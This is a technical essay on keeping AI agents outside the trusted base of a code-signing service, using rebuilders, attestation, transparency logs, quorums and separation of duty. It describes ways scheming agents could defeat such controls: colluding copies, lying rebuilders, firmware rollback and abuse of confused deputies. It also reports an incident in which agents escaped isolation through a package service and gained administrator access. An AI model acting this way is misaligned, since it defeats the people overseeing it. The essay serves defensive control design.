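All these comparisons assume that an honest compiler translates correctly. Large compilers have bugs, and an agent could exploit a known one by writing source that looks innocent but that the compiler turns into a dangerous program. Rebuilders would get the same hash, and reviewers would see nothing wrong unless they knew about the bug.

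A verified compiler comes with a proof that it preserves a program's meaning. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed and verified in Rocq. Its theorem is a refinement, like those for seL4: if the C language defines a program's behaviour, the compiled code does only what the source allows.

Independent testing supports the value of CompCert's proof. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that randomly generated programs had exposed hundreds of bugs in widely used C compilers. In CompCert, they found wrong translations only in parts the proof did not cover at the time.

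Even a verified compiler can be vulnerable to Thompson's attack. CompCert's theorem covers its algorithm, but an ordinary compiler turns that algorithm into a running program and could insert a backdoor as it does so. Wheeler's earlier paper cites Wolfgang Goerigk's argument that proofs about a compiler must cover the compiler's own binary. CakeML's developers have done this for their verified compiler, which compiles a language related to ML, by running it on itself inside a proof system.

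Proving the finished binary correct, as the xv6 agents did, avoids this problem, but the proof needs repair after almost every change. With a verified compiler, developers can change a program freely and get a faithful translation each time. They still need a separate proof that the source meets its specification, and they have to accept the compiler's limits. CompCert, for example, produces slower code than the most aggressive ordinary compilers.

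Direct proof looks feasible for the key store, which is small and changes rarely. Rebuilding and comparing is the only one of these methods that already works for the thousands of other packages on a company's servers.

### Rebuilders that run the same model

Levsen counts five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora, and asks for more so that users don't have to trust him alone. A participant in the discussion of Fedora's *F43 Change Proposal* also sees value in having several independently managed rebuilders confirm one another's results. Neither addresses what happens if the rebuilders' managers all hand the work to the same AI model.

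Two rebuilders are independent if nothing can make both report the same false result. Running them at separate companies and in separate datacentres doesn't ensure this if copies of one model have administrator rights at both. The copies may share a hidden goal from training, or may all follow the same instruction planted in a package's source.

A rebuilder can also lie very easily by repeating the official hash, which is public, without building anything. To prevent copying, the organisers can have every rebuilder commit to its result before anyone, including the official build server, reveals a hash. A liar would then have to predict the hash of the altered binary. Copies of one model might still manage this without communicating if each made the same change to the same source.

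A rebuild needs no judgement, so a fixed script can fetch the source, run the compiler and compute the hash, and people can review that script once. The model is useful when a build fails. A company could let agents diagnose the failure on a copy of the machine and propose a fix, but give them no access to the rebuilder itself or to the key that signs its reports. The model would then be outside the trusted base for those reports, even if every rebuilder used it for debugging.

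Where agents do administer the rebuilders, the threshold for matching reports should exceed the number that any one model can corrupt. Suppose one model runs three of five rebuilders, a second model runs the fourth and people run the fifth. With a threshold of three, the first model could approve any binary alone, so the threshold has to be four. The first model could still block every release by withholding its reports, so it stays in the trusted base for availability. The threshold also has to exceed the number of rebuilders that share any one administrator, hosting company or compiler binary.

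The signing service can build this into its specification. If *g* is the source that people reviewed and *h* is the hash of the binary, the rule becomes:

```
sign(h, g, approvals, reports) may return s only if
    s is a signature on h, and
    approvals contains valid approvals of g
        from at least 2 different people on the approver list, and
    reports contains valid reports that g builds to h
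        from at least 4 different rebuilders on the rebuilder list
```

A single build server can no longer get an altered binary signed. The list of rebuilders is now as sensitive as the list of approvers, because an agent that could add four names to it could supply all the reports itself.

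## What can a hardware root of trust prove about a running machine?

The signing service's new rule stops it from signing a binary that doesn't match reviewed source. But the approval checker that enforces the rule is a program on a server, and an agent that operates the server could start a different checker that skips the rule. The owners therefore need to know which program is running. *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (Google, 2025) points out that they can't find out by asking the code, since a false checker can report that it is the real one. The evidence has to come from a root of trust, which is the hardware and the first code it runs. Everyone assumes these work correctly, and all later checks start from them.

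### From the first code to the running program

When a server powers on, its processor first runs a small program in read-only memory (ROM). The factory builds this program into the chip, and nobody can change it afterwards, not even an agent with administrator rights. The ROM program loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system kernel, and the kernel starts the approval checker. Each stage decides what runs next, so each has to examine the next one before handing over control. In the specification for Caliptra, an open root of trust, each piece of firmware fetches, authenticates and measures the next piece, in that order, before running it (CHIPS Alliance, 2024).

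In **secure boot**, each stage of startup checks a digital signature on the next and refuses to run it if the signature is missing or wrong. The chip stores the public key for the first check, or a hash of it, in ROM or in fuses, which can be set only once. Secure boot accepts any code with a valid signature, including an old version with a known flaw, so chips also store a minimum version number. Caliptra's firmware needs two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. If the owner's key is in the fuses, the chip won't start firmware that only the vendor has signed.

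**Measured boot** blocks nothing. Each stage computes a hash of the next one and records it before running it. Many servers keep this record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only "extend" a register, which replaces its value as follows:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The boot registers reset only when the machine restarts. The table shows one register at three stages, first in an untampered boot and then in one where an agent has replaced the kernel.

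| Program measured | Honest boot | Altered kernel |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | r₀ = 0 | r₀ = 0 |
| Bootloader, with hash *b* | r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ *b*) | r₁ = H(r₀ ‖ *b*) |
| Kernel, with hash *k* or *k′* | r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ *k*) | r₂′ = H(r₁ ‖ *k′*) |
| Checker, with hash *c* | r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ *c*) | r₃′ = H(r₂′ ‖ *c*) |

The honest bootloader records *k′* before the altered kernel starts, so the kernel cannot prevent it. The kernel can still record any value for later programs, but to hide itself it would have to find a value *x* for which H(r₂′ ‖ *x*) equals r₃. With a 256-bit hash, each guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of working.

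This argument fails if the first stage is malicious, because its ROM program could record the hashes of legitimate programs while loading others, and every later value would look right. Overflow is a smaller danger. Caliptra's ROM can hold only eight measurements before the rest of its firmware starts. If there are more, the specification requires the chip to disable attestation until the next full restart. Otherwise, an attacker might fill the list to keep a later measurement from being recorded.

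### Remote attestation

The owners are usually somewhere else, and an altered kernel could send them a copy of r₃ from last week. Remote attestation solves this by having the root of trust sign the value:

1. A separate computer, the verifier, sends the server a new random number.
2. The root of trust signs the random number together with the register's value, using a private key that stays inside the chip.
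3. The verifier checks the signature, and follows a chain of certificates to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip from a known manufacturer.
4. The verifier compares the value with a list of accepted ones, which the owners compute from the binaries that their rebuilders reproduced.
5. If the value is on the list, the verifier gives the server something it needs, such as a short-lived credential for sending requests to the signing device.

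Without the credential, a server that failed the check could keep running as before. The verifier and its list are part of the trusted base for integrity, so the agents that run the server must not also run the verifier.

Caliptra also ties the signing key to the software. At each start, the chip combines a secret from its fuses with the hash of its first changeable firmware and with its debug settings, and derives a key from the result. Altered firmware gets a different key and a certificate that lists the altered firmware's hash. It cannot compute the key that the unaltered version would have received. The debug settings matter because some of them let an operator read a customer's data directly from the chip.

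A measurement describes a program as it was when it loaded. If an attacker takes over the checker an hour later by sending it a malformed request, the register doesn't change. Unmitigated Risk describes a service for issuing digital certificates that narrows this gap by producing a new attestation for every certificate it signs. Each attestation includes the certificate's hash, which links the certificate to a particular measured program. This shows that the right program was loaded at the moment of signing, but not that its memory was still intact.

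Attestation also doesn't show whether the program works correctly. If the reviewed checker counts one person's approval twice, a perfect attestation proves that a checker with that flaw is running. Relying on attestation therefore requires an assumption about how the program behaves, which *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit. Its system, Omega, measures the models, tools and add-ons that an agent uses, and the paper assumes that each behaves "according to its attested measurement". That is reasonable for a small program with a proof of correctness. For an AI model, the measurement is a hash of its weights, which shows that the weights haven't changed but not what the model will do or whether it is scheming.

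Omega's other use of attestation is more helpful. Omega runs each agent in a sandbox, and a separate component outside the agent's control checks each action against a policy. Attesting that component gives users evidence, independent of the agent's honesty, that the restrictions are in force.

### Separate chips and shared processors

Until recently, nearly all roots of trust were secret designs, so buyers had to take the maker's word for what was in them. OpenTitan and Caliptra are attempts to change this.

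OpenTitan is a complete security chip with a public design. Google and its partners spent seven years on it, and the non-profit company lowRISC helps maintain it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that a version made by Nuvoton was in Chromebooks already on sale, and that Google expected to deploy the chip in its datacentres later that year. The developers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night.

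Caliptra is a smaller block that chipmakers build into their own processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its chain of keys in less than 200 milliseconds. The specification lists Google's and Microsoft's cloud chips and AMD's server chips as committed users. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, reported "broad adoption" but named no products, so Caliptra's deployment is harder to confirm than OpenTitan's. Microsoft publishes the test results for each release, and outside firms formally verify parts of the design.

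A separate root-of-trust chip and Caliptra, which is built into the processor, each have their own core and memory, so a hostile program on the main processor shares no cache with them. The separate chip communicates over wires on the circuit board, and CHIPS Alliance says that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass its checks by attaching a device to those wires. This attack is much harder against Caliptra because it is inside the processor.

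An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of the main processor. On servers it often takes the form of a confidential virtual machine, which encrypts its memory and should stay private even from the hypervisor that runs it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the aim as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Enclaves can run far larger programs than a security chip can, including AI models. But Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note that in Intel's version, TDX, the host still shares physical hardware with the virtual machine it should not be able to observe.

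Unmitigated Risk recommends keeping long-lived keys in a separate, tamper-resistant device that their owner physically holds, and using cloud enclaves only for narrow claims, such as which program handled a request. Past attacks on enclaves support this advice.

### Attacks on server enclaves

Researchers have broken server enclaves repeatedly since 2025. The first four attacks in the table require physical access to the machine, and the other five require only software.

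| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Motherboard, with a module costing under €50 | Sensitive data from protected servers |
| WireTap, 2025 | Memory connections | Data protected by Intel's SGX enclaves |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Operating system and memory connections, with equipment costing under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
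| DDRop, September 2026 | Server software and brief physical access, with a device costing under $200 | Old data passed off as new on Intel and AMD; forged reports on Intel TDX |
| StackWarp, January 2026 | Host software | Attacker's code running inside AMD virtual machines |
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Host software | Reading and changing AMD virtual machines; forged reports |
| Theft of AMD's root secret, May 2026 | Host software and stored firmware | Forged reports for any firmware version on one chip generation |
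| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Reading and changing AMD virtual machines; forged reports |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Reading data from AMD virtual machines |

The physical attacks turned out to be much cheaper than people had assumed. *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail, cites an earlier estimate of $170,000 for the equipment (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Some of the researchers behind Battering RAM, an attack announced by the Belgian university KU Leuven, later worked on DDRop. *DDRop* compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The processor can tell that a page is encrypted but not whether it is the latest version. Designers gave up that check, and some other protections, to encrypt the large memories that servers need. *Poster* reports that Intel cannot fix the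 encryption in existing processors with an update.

The chipmakers replied that their products do not promise protection against physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel restated the position it had taken on WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, and it gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about another attack that needs access to the motherboard. These replies are consistent with the companies' published threat models, but many customers buy enclaves precisely to protect their data from the datacentre operator, who has physical access to every machine.

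Chuang and colleagues showed that an attestation key stolen from one Intel processor can be used to sign false reports on any processor. They passed Nvidia's attestation for its confidential GPUs by presenting a report from someone else's computer, while running AI workloads with no protection. An attacker who buys one genuine Intel chip can therefore fool a verifier that accepts any such chip. A company can avoid this by accepting only the individual chips it has installed in guarded rooms, a remedy that Chuang and colleagues say some services are now adopting.

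An AI agent would need a human accomplice, willing or deceived, for the physical attacks but not for the software ones. An agent that administers servers may already have the access that the software attacks require. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misled AMD's security processor during start-up, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack worked every time. *Mior* (2026) achieved much the same result by a different method. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD dated its own firmware fix for Mior to August but planned to give server makers the full platform update only in December.

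Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, show how an attack can survive updates altogether. AMD's chips sign reports with a key that depends on the firmware version, so that a thief who breaks old firmware cannot imitate new firmware. Each chip has a root secret, *R*. In simplified form, firmware with version number *v*, from 0 to 255, receives a secret that the chip makes by hashing *R* repeatedly:

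secret for version *v* = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*R*)

Version 10's secret is *R* hashed 245 times, and version 11's is *R* hashed 244 times. Version 11 can compute version 10's secret by hashing its own once more, but version 10 cannot reverse a hash to get version 11's. The scheme works as long as nobody learns *R*. The first generation of chips to use it was called Milan. On those chips, Shen and Qin loaded outdated firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then extracted *R* using only software. They could then produce valid reports for any firmware version, including ones that fix the flaw.

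A company that had installed every update would still be exposed if an agent could put old firmware back. The company couldn't tell from a report whether this had happened, because a forged report would be indistinguishable from a real one. Verifiers would be safest if they stopped relying on reports from Milan chips whose operators they don't trust. The case also shows that a separate core is not enough by itself, since AMD's reports come from a small, separate processor.

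### Public logs of accepted software

Even a perfect chip doesn't help if an agent can edit the verifier's list of accepted measurements. The agent could add the hash of its own checker, and attestation would then correctly report that an accepted program was running. The owners can make such a change visible by publishing the list in a transparency log, a public record that allows only additions.

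The log's keeper arranges the entries in a hash tree. With eight entries, the keeper hashes each one to get *h*1 to *h*8, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. This last hash is the root, and it changes if any entry changes.

To show that the third entry is in the log, the keeper supplies three hashes: *h*4, the hash that covers entries 1 and 2, and the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes the entry itself to get *h*3 and then computes:

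```
h34   = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
root  = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log. The length of this inclusion proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so a proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed the log's earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, with root *h*1234, and has eight today. The keeper supplies *h*5678, and anyone who saved yesterday's root can check that H(*h*1234 ‖ *h*5678) is today's root. If the keeper had altered the second entry overnight, the computed hash would not match today's root.

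Neither proof stops a keeper from maintaining a clean log for auditors and a second log with an extra entry for the victim. Each log would be consistent with its own past. Independent witnesses guard against this. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that it extends the last root that witness signed, and verifiers ignore roots without enough signatures.

Unmitigated Risk says that users then have to trust only the chip's maker and any one of the witnesses. That holds if every witness must sign, but a service that requires all of them stops whenever one is offline. If a root instead needs signatures from only *k* of *n* witnesses, two conflicting logs need 2*k* signatures between them. An honest witness will sign for only one log, but a dishonest one will sign for both, so *f* dishonest witnesses can get both logs enough signatures when *n* + *f* ≥ 2*k*. With five witnesses and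 a threshold of three, one dishonest witness is enough. Raising the threshold to four raises that number to three. Witnesses administered by copies of the same model should count as one, and the same applies to rebuilders.

This technology is already widely used. Browsers reject website certificates that are missing from public logs, and the Sigstore service logs signatures on software. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists a plan from engineers at Microsoft and KonaSense to log each package of a server's firmware separately. The packages' measurements would form a hash tree whose root goes into a TPM register, so a verifier could confirm one package without receiving the whole image.

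A log lets people detect a bad entry if they check it, but does not prevent one. The owners could make verifiers wait a day before accepting a new measurement, to give people time to object. An urgent patch would also have to wait, unless a quorum of people agreed to skip the delay.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute uses Apple's servers to answer AI requests that a user's device can't handle. It combines attestation with a transparency log, in which Apple publishes every production build of the server software. A user's device communicates only with servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log. Apple also provides a virtual research environment in which outsiders can run the published software and test Apple's claims about it.

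To give one user a server that copied their requests, Apple would have to publish that server's software or break the attestation. The same is true of a rogue administrator, or an agent working as one. This improves on a written privacy promise, which nobody outside a company can check.

Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips that sign the measurements, has physical possession of the servers, and writes the software on the user's device that checks the log. An update to the device could remove that check. The published software may also contain flaws that outsiders have missed. The measurement identifies the model that answers a request but does not show that its answers are honest. For the secrecy of users' requests, Private Cloud Compute removes the ordinary server administrator from the trusted base but leaves Apple's hardware and device software in it.

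### What an agent can reach

Agents may maintain several of the things that attestation depends on. The table shows what an agent could do with each.

| Under the agent's control | What the agent could do | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Installation of firmware | Put back an old signed version with a known flaw | Minimum version numbers in fuses |
| Firmware signing key | Get its own firmware past secure boot | A second signature from another organisation |
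| List of accepted measurements | Get its own program past attestation | Quorum approval and a public log |
| Secrets at the chip factory | Imitate genuine chips | A further secret that the owner adds on delivery |
| Chip design files | Put a trap door in every chip made from them | Independent review and proofs about the design |

Secure boot and measured boot protect each other to some extent. An agent with the firmware signing key can defeat secure boot, but its firmware still has a different hash, which a verifier will detect. An agent that can also edit the list of accepted hashes defeats both. The owners should therefore keep control of the key separate from control of the list, even if that means using different people and models to maintain them.

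A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that an update is an improvement. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an official AMD firmware update silently switched off memory encryption on consumer processors. Signature checks can be faulty too. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's chips used an insecure hash to check updates to microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, and would load malicious updates.

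The factory needs particular care because a chip's identity starts there. CHIPS Alliance warns that equipment which writes secrets into chips might leak them or give several chips the same one, and that an attacker might get the manufacturer to certify a false chip. Caliptra lets the owner burn more random data into the fuses when a chip arrives. The chip then derives a new identity from the factory's secret and the owner's data. Someone who copied the factory's secret earlier cannot imitate the new identity, provided that the owner registers the genuine chip.

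### Inspecting chips

Open designs help with the last row of the table, since anyone can look for a trap door in the files. But OpenTitan has more than 275 contributors, so it faces the same risk as xz. A trap door in ROM would also be permanent, because no update can change the code there.

Even if a chip's design is flawless, the factory may have made something different. Nobody can rebuild a chip and compare it bit for bit, as people do with software. Electrical tests show only that a chip behaves correctly on the inputs testers try. Microscopes can reveal the circuits themselves, but photographing the inner layers requires stripping the chip down, which destroys it, so a chip inspected this way can't be used in a server.

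Inspectors can therefore examine only a sample of each batch. If a fraction *p* of the chips are altered and inspectors can recognise an altered one, examining *n* chips finds at least one with probability roughly 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a corrupt factory has altered a tenth of a large batch, examining 30 chips gives a 96% chance of finding an altered one. If someone has intercepted a delivery of 1,000 chips and swapped one, examining 30 gives only a 3% chance of finding it.

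Independent laboratories can test how well a chip resists attack. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes tests of OpenTitan's engineering and production chips before their deployment in servers and Chromebooks. The tests led to several hardening measures. They are good evidence about the design and the samples the laboratory received.

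The owners can reduce the signing service's dependence on any one chip by buying signing devices from two makers with separate designs and factories. Each device would hold its own key, and customers' machines would install an update only if it carried both signatures. An altered chip in one device could then block updates but could not get a malicious one installed.

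## How can AI agents operate a security system without holding its authority?

The signing devices sign any request that satisfies their rule, whoever sends it. Someone still has to run the service around them by preparing releases, restarting machines, installing patches and keeping the lists of approvers and rebuilders up to date. AI agents can do nearly all of this work from outside the trusted base for integrity if the owners limit them to preparing changes and have something the agents do not control decide whether each change takes effect.

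### From proposal to effect

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) divides each action into three steps. The model proposes an action by choosing from a fixed list and filling in the details. A reference monitor, which is a conventional program with no AI model in it, decides whether the policy allows the action. If it does, a trusted adapter carries the action out. As long as the monitor is correct and checks every action, the model cannot cause one that the policy forbids.

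It is easy to approve a description of a change instead of the change itself. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes an approval system for agents that run commands on a Windows machine. The system's first version compared only the agent's stated intention with the approved one. An agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and have the system run the replacement. In two of seven tests, the replacement deleted a file that the system should have protected. Jing then tied each approval to the exact bytes of the script and made the system check them again just before running it. A later version let agents reuse old approvals, so Jing made each approval valid only once. Running attacks exposed these flaws, which design review had missed.

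Jing also tried 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form. When agents ran commands directly, 98.3% of the attacks worked. Rules and approvals cut this to 30.8%, and an operating system sandbox cut it to 7.7%. The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox, but 5 of 66 attacks also took effect against the real one. The sandbox also blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks.

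Rules about commands miss some of the commands they are meant to block, because people can write the same command in many ways. Requests to the signing service are easier to check because its key store accepts only one kind of request, in a fixed format, and has no commands to interpret.

### Separation of duty and quorums

Businesses separated these powers long before they had computers. One employee orders goods, a second confirms that they arrived, and a third pays the invoice, so an employee who wants to pay a fictitious supplier needs accomplices. David Clark and David Wilson brought this practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their model, users can change important data only through certified procedures, and the computer keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data. A person who certifies a procedure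 may not run it.

Agents can technically satisfy such a rule while defeating its purpose. Jing quotes an observation from an industry analysis that people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other". Jing's experiments do not cover this collusion. The owners of the signing service should treat all copies of one model as a single party, as they do when they count rebuilders.

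Quorum approval extends separation of duty to larger groups. If an action needs approval from *k* of *n* parties, *k* corrupt parties can approve it on their own, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block it by withholding approval. With five approvers and a quorum of two, two corrupt approvers can approve a malicious release, and it takes four to block a good one. With five rebuilders and a quorum of four, it takes four corrupt rebuilders to approve a malicious release, and two can block a good one.

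### Splitting the key

A threshold signature scheme divides a private key into *n* shares so that any *k* holders can sign together, but fewer cannot. The split key therefore enforces the required number of approvals, whereas usually a program counts the approvals and then uses a key.

A 2-of-3 example with tiny numbers shows how. All arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. Let the private key be *s* = 7. Pick a random number, say 4, and define a line:

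f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 13)

The three holders receive f(1) = 11, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 6. One share reveals nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line that passes through that share. Two shares determine the line, and therefore the key:

s = 2·f(1) − f(2) = 22 − 2 = 20 = 7 (mod 13)

The holders can sign without ever putting the key together. Suppose that the signature on a message is *s* × *m*, where *m* is a number computed from the message. If *m* is 3, the signature is 21, or 8 modulo 13. The first holder returns 11 × 3 = 33, or 7, and the second returns 2 × 3 = 6. Anyone can combine the two answers:

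2·7 − 6 = 8 (mod 13)

In this toy version, anyone could work out the key by dividing 8 by 3. Real schemes of this type, such as BLS signatures, replace *m* with a point on an elliptic curve, and nobody has published a practical way to reverse that multiplication.

Splitting a signing key among several holders helps only if each holder decides separately whether to sign. If they all sign whatever one approval checker forwards to them, an agent that controls the checker controls the key. The holders should also generate their shares jointly, because anyone who generated the whole key and then split it could have kept a copy.

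A simpler method is enough for the signing service. Three devices each hold an ordinary key, and customers' machines install an update if it carries valid signatures from any two. The machines need three public keys instead of one, but the method works with any signature scheme and leaves less to verify. One device can also fail without stopping updates, which isn't possible with a pair of devices that must both sign.

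### Using a key without holding it

Hardware can let a program use a key without revealing the key to it. Unmitigated Risk describes programs that keep a Mac user's login keys in a separate secure processor. An attacker with full control of the Mac's main processor cannot extract the keys but can still request signatures. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in its design for an agent operating system, which gives an agent's code a handle for requesting signatures but never the key.

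This does not limit what an agent gets signed while it has access, and a signature on a malicious release stays valid afterwards.

The component that protects the key therefore has to check the policy itself. In Unmitigated Risk's certificate service, one component examines each applicant and another issues the certificate. The issuing component re-examines the applicant's hardware in case the first component has been compromised. In the signing service, each of the three key stores likewise checks the approvers' signatures and the rebuilders' reports, which removes the separate approval checker that the devices would otherwise have to trust.

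Agents still need credentials to submit requests, and short lifetimes limit the harm if one is stolen. Unmitigated Risk's certificates last seven days, so a thief who copies a certificate's key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. The signing service could give agents credentials that last an hour, but this achieves little if an agent can renew its credential without any check. Short lifetimes also don't work for signatures on releases, which have to stay valid for as long as customers install them.

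### The root key ceremony

The domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses, relies on several of these methods. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records, in a chain that starts at the root. Two organisations hold the root's keys. ICANN, a non-profit that coordinates the system, has a key that signs only other keys. The company Verisign has a key that signs the rest of the root's records, and replaces it every three months.

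ICANN therefore has to sign Verisign's new keys every quarter, which it does in a public ceremony. Duane Wessels of Verisign lists the steps in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023):

1. A month or two ahead, Verisign sends ICANN a file with the keys to be signed.
2. At the ceremony, staff take the signing device from a safe in a locked room, along with a laptop whose operating system is on a disc that nobody can alter.
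3. Representatives of the internet community activate the device with smart cards.
4. The laptop displays the file's hash as a list of words. A Verisign employee reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent, and everyone compares the two lists.
5. If they match, the administrator tells the program to sign, and ICANN returns the signatures, usually the next day.

According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the signing devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. Outsiders can check much of what happens. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, camera footage, logs and laptop operating system from the August 2026 ceremony.

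An agent could prepare Verisign's file, store it for two months and draft the script without being able to sign anything. But if the same agent produced both the file and the words that Verisign's employee reads out, comparing them would show only that two copies of the agent's work matched. The ceremony confirms where the file came from but trusts Verisign for its contents.

A ceremony takes months to prepare, so ICANN signs for emergencies in advance. In 2026 it was replacing its own key, and the new key was planned to start signing on 11 October, according to DNS-OARC. In August, IANA logged four signing runs: one for going ahead with the change, one for staying at the current stage and two for backing out. A ceremony officer writing for LACNIC explains that organisers have to allow for emergencies such as withdrawing the new key.

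### Confused deputies

An agent that cannot perform an action may be able to get a more powerful service to perform it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write to the directory where it recorded statistics, and that directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

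The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and its user's, and no way to specify which one to use. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. Having the compiler reject certain file names would not have solved the problem, because the company could add another sensitive file at any time. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

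Hardy's remedy is the access capability. The user supplies a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses another for its statistics. Similarly, a driver on seL4 must supply a capability for any file that a logging service writes on its behalf. The signing service needs the same protection for its backups. Otherwise, an agent could ask a service that can restore any file to restore an altered list of approvers.

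*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a serious incident at OpenAI in which a shared service was the confused deputy. The company was training and testing agents with some safeguards switched off. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could use a service that fetched software packages. They got this service to send other requests for them, and used its storage to communicate between runs that were supposed to be isolated. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. A read-only store of packages that people had already approved would have met the agents' legitimate needs without making connections for them.

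### Models as judges and policy writers

Fixed rules cannot settle some questions, such as whether a configuration change fits its stated purpose, so owners may want a model to judge them. Let *R* be the set of requests that the rules and human approvers allow, and *M* the set that the model allows. If a request needs both, the system carries out *R* ∩ *M*, so a malicious model can block requests in *R* but cannot add any. If the model's approval is enough by itself, the system carries out *R* ∪ *M*, and a malicious model can get any request carried out.

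| Use of the model's verdict | Worst the model can do | In the base for integrity? | In the base for availability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its approval is enough | Allow a forbidden action | Yes | Yes |
| It decides whether to ask a person | Allow a forbidden action without asking | Yes | Yes |
| It can veto what the rules and people allow | Block everything | No | Yes |
| It can object, and people can overrule it | Cause delay | No | Yes, if the delay breaks the policy |

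A model that can veto requests can block a security patch, which leaves a known flaw open to other attackers. A quorum of people should therefore be able to overrule the model's veto.

Several recent designs put models inside the trusted base, sometimes without listing them as part of it. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a model writes the access policy for each task, calculates a risk score and estimates its own uncertainty. A security officer reviews the request only if either number is above a threshold. A dishonest or deceived model could write a permissive policy and report low numbers, and no person would review the request.

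In their security analysis, Zou and colleagues list no models in AgentKernel's trusted base, but they later acknowledge that it includes two model-based classifiers. One screens incoming text for hidden instructions, and the other judges actions that the fixed rules leave unclear. The researchers ask whether the fixed rules and the operating system's own restrictions would be enough without the second classifier.

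Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, place classifiers outside the trusted base but let some policy decisions, such as how sensitive a piece of data is, depend on them. They correctly say that enforcement is still deterministic once the classifier has answered. But if the classifier labels a secret file as public, even a perfect enforcement program will release it, so the classifier is in the trusted base for secrecy.

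Jing tested three leading models as judges by instructing them to require approval before any dangerous action. They permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations, but Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent might confirm its own request. The figure therefore makes the models look worse than they were, and is better evidence of the danger of having no independent approver than of how well models recognise danger. The models' inconsistency is harder to attribute to the scoring. Jing gave each model every case five times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the answers agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

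A model can write policies from outside the trusted base if its policies can only narrow what people have already allowed. AgentKernel works this way, granting an agent only the permissions that its developer, its operator and the current context all allow. The wider limit set by people holds whatever the model writes, but owners who also need the narrower limit to hold are trusting the model, which puts it inside the base for that limit. Suppose people let an agent restart any of 20 machines and rely on a model to narrow this to the one machine that a task concerns. If the model fails to do so, the agent can restart all 20.

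### The human approver

The signing rule can establish that two people approved a release, but not that they read it. Suppose agents submit 60 changes a day, each with 50 lines. An approver who reads 100 lines an hour needs half an hour for each change, or 30 hours for a day's changes. An approver with six hours available can spend six minutes on each. Most changes will be harmless, which gives tired approvers reason to expect the same of the next one. An agent that wanted to hide a trap door could also submit it on a busy day.

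More approvers would help, but the owners can also reduce the number of decisions. Changes to the status page need no approval, because the page cannot break the policy. For other changes, the owners can limit how many requests agents may submit, so that extra work waits in a queue instead of shortening each review. In Jing's system, an unanswered request counts as refused after a fixed time, so an overworked approver causes delay instead of letting requests through unreviewed.

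Two people still cannot read the millions of lines of agent-written code in a large product, so they have to reserve careful reading for a small trusted base.

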